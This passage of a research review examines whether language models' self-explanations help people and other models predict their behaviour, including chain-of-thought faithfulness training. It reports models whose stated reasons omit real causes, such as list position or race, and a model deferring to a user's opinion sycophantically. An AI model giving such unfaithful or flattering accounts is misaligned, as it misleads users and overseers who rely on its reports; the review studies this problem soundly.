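Earlier results on automated tests suggest that gains for language models are weak evidence of gains for people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) therefore tested both people and language models. The models being explained were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, which answered yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?".

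Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15. These gains are probably inflated, because the models could decline to guess. On one set of questions, the weaker model was right only 40.5 percent of the time without explanations, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Explanations may have helped partly by making that model more willing to answer.

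The 28 people who predicted GPT-4's answers improved much less, from 61.4 to 63.4 percent correct, which could easily be due to chance. But their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. After reading it, a participant wrongly predicted that the model would call police work dangerous.

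The language models' predictions matched people's only about 60 percent of the time, compared with around 50 percent expected by chance. An applicant might therefore learn little from an explanation that greatly helped a language model.

### Unusual behaviour in ordinary conversations

Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations on much less orderly material, mostly real conversations with chatbots. Their system looks for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the two parameters a and b, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

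An observer reads the conversation and a description of one edit, and judges whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B were also asked to explain their own behaviour, but their explanations did not improve the judgements of any of the five observers, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to the far stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

The researchers then trained both models to write explanations like the system's reports, which list causes along with the experiments that support them. These explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones. The trained models described specific edits very confidently and were often wrong. Strong observers could already predict well from the conversation alone, so believing the explanations could reduce their accuracy more.

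Tools that read a model's internal activity didn't help either. One translates this activity into text. The text usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but described one as causing the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered.

### Why the results differ

The choice of model does not explain why Mayne and colleagues found gains and Karvonen and colleagues did not, because both tested Qwen3-8B. In the first study, its explanations had a normalised gain of 29 percent on the records and dilemmas. Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering only in that study, but this probably isn't the main reason for the different results, because the Gemma 3 models did not reason first there and still helped observers.

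A more likely reason is the kind of question asked. A patient's record has about a dozen features with familiar meanings, and an explanation can list the ones that matter, but in a long conversation almost any phrase could be the cause. Selecting for unexpected behaviour also removes the cases where an ordinary explanation would be right. Mayne and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they ran their test on short written questions about social stereotypes, the normalised gain was 9 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35 percent for both in the main experiment.

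The researchers also differed in how they chose which changes to test. Mayne and colleagues changed at most two features, which kept the new record close to the explained one, and the gain shrank when they allowed more changes. Karvonen and colleagues used edits that their system had flagged as worth testing. About half of these made little difference to the behaviour, so a merely plausible explanation would not help an observer identify the ones that did. By contrast, Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the explanation seemed to answer.

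Even small differences in wording affect the results. Hong and Roth altered some questions by fixed rules, such as changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?", and had language models write other alterations. People's accuracy rose by 6 points when the new question included an extra relevant fact, but fell by 2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5.

Stronger observers usually gain less from explanations. In the study of records and dilemmas, the three weaker observers gained 11 to 12 points and the two stronger ones about 5. But observer strength cannot explain why the untrained explanations failed in the conversations, because those explanations didn't help weak observers either. Neither study used the other's questions, so it is unclear how much each difference between them matters.

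### Training models to be predictable

Chen and colleagues suggested training models directly on how well observers could predict them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this for the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In the main version, they

1. add a cue to a question, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B;
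2. have the model answer the question with and without the cue;
3. show an observer the reasoning from the version with the cue, and ask it to predict the answer without the cue;
4. have the model rewrite its reasoning if the prediction was wrong, up to ten times, until the observer gets it right;
5. train the model to produce the successful reasoning and avoid the unsuccessful reasoning, then repeat the process.

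The reasoning should therefore indicate that the cue mattered when it changed the answer, and not when it didn't. The researchers scored this with the geometric mean of observers' rates of correct judgment in the two cases. For gpt-oss-120b, the score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, observers caught 87 percent of the answers that a cue had changed, up from 12 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent.

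In one example, a woman ate a donut her husband was saving, and the user suggests that this was no big deal. Before training, the model reasoned that the offence was minor and agreed. After training, it still agreed, but its reasoning now showed that it was deferring to the user. It called the act inconsiderate, then said it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

The method worked less well outside this setting. When a cue pointed away from an answer instead of toward one, the score rose only from 53 to 57. With more varied alterations written by a language model, observers' accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, this gain came from the answers becoming easier to predict without the reasoning, so the reasoning was no more informative. Training on either cues or the varied alterations did not improve results on the other.

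Karvonen and colleagues compared two kinds of training that closely match the two questions about a refused loan. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B to explain its behaviour and another to say whether a particular edit would change it. They tested both versions on posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with the user's opinion added.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | User's opinion had changed the verdict | User's opinion had made little difference |
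|---|---|---|
| Trained to explain: names the opinion as a reason | 84% | 82% |
| Trained to predict: says the verdict would change without the opinion | 82% | 9% |

The version trained to explain cited the user's opinion as a cause almost regardless of whether it had affected the answer, while the version trained to predict usually identified correctly whether it had. But the larger Qwen model learned to give better explanations, citing the opinion in 61 percent of cases where it had affected the answer and 31 percent of cases where it had not.

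Training to predict also improved results on new conversations, where both models came close to Claude Opus 4.8. So an applicant who can't submit trial applications might do better to ask such a model "Would you approve me without the delinquency?" than "Why did you refuse me?"

### Helpful explanations that omit the real causes

Mayne and colleagues consider an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour. Hong and Roth caution that an explanation can do this without describing how the model decided. They seem to be right, because explanations written by a different model provided most of the gain in prediction, even though they do not report the first model's computation.

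A false reason can still lead to correct predictions. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts when it came first in the list, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. Karvonen and colleagues found that the show's position mattered more. When it came last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. Someone who believed the stated reason would probably still have predicted the choice correctly if the researchers had replaced some of the other shows, and only moving *Phineas and Ferb* would have exposed the mistake.

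An explanation can therefore be useful for a limited set of questions without reporting the real causes. This becomes harder as the set grows because, as in the toy model, correct predictions for every possible change would usually reveal the causes. Current tests are far less demanding. In the largest one, the records differed in no more than two features, and observers who had read the explanations still made wrong predictions about a fifth of the time.

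How much this matters depends on why someone wants the explanation. In one of the income predictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer when the entries for race and marital status changed, but its explanation mentioned neither. Mayne and colleagues did not find that explanations were generally more misleading when race, sex or age changed. But a high average score would not reassure an applicant like Baron's Alex, who needs to know whether race affected his own case.
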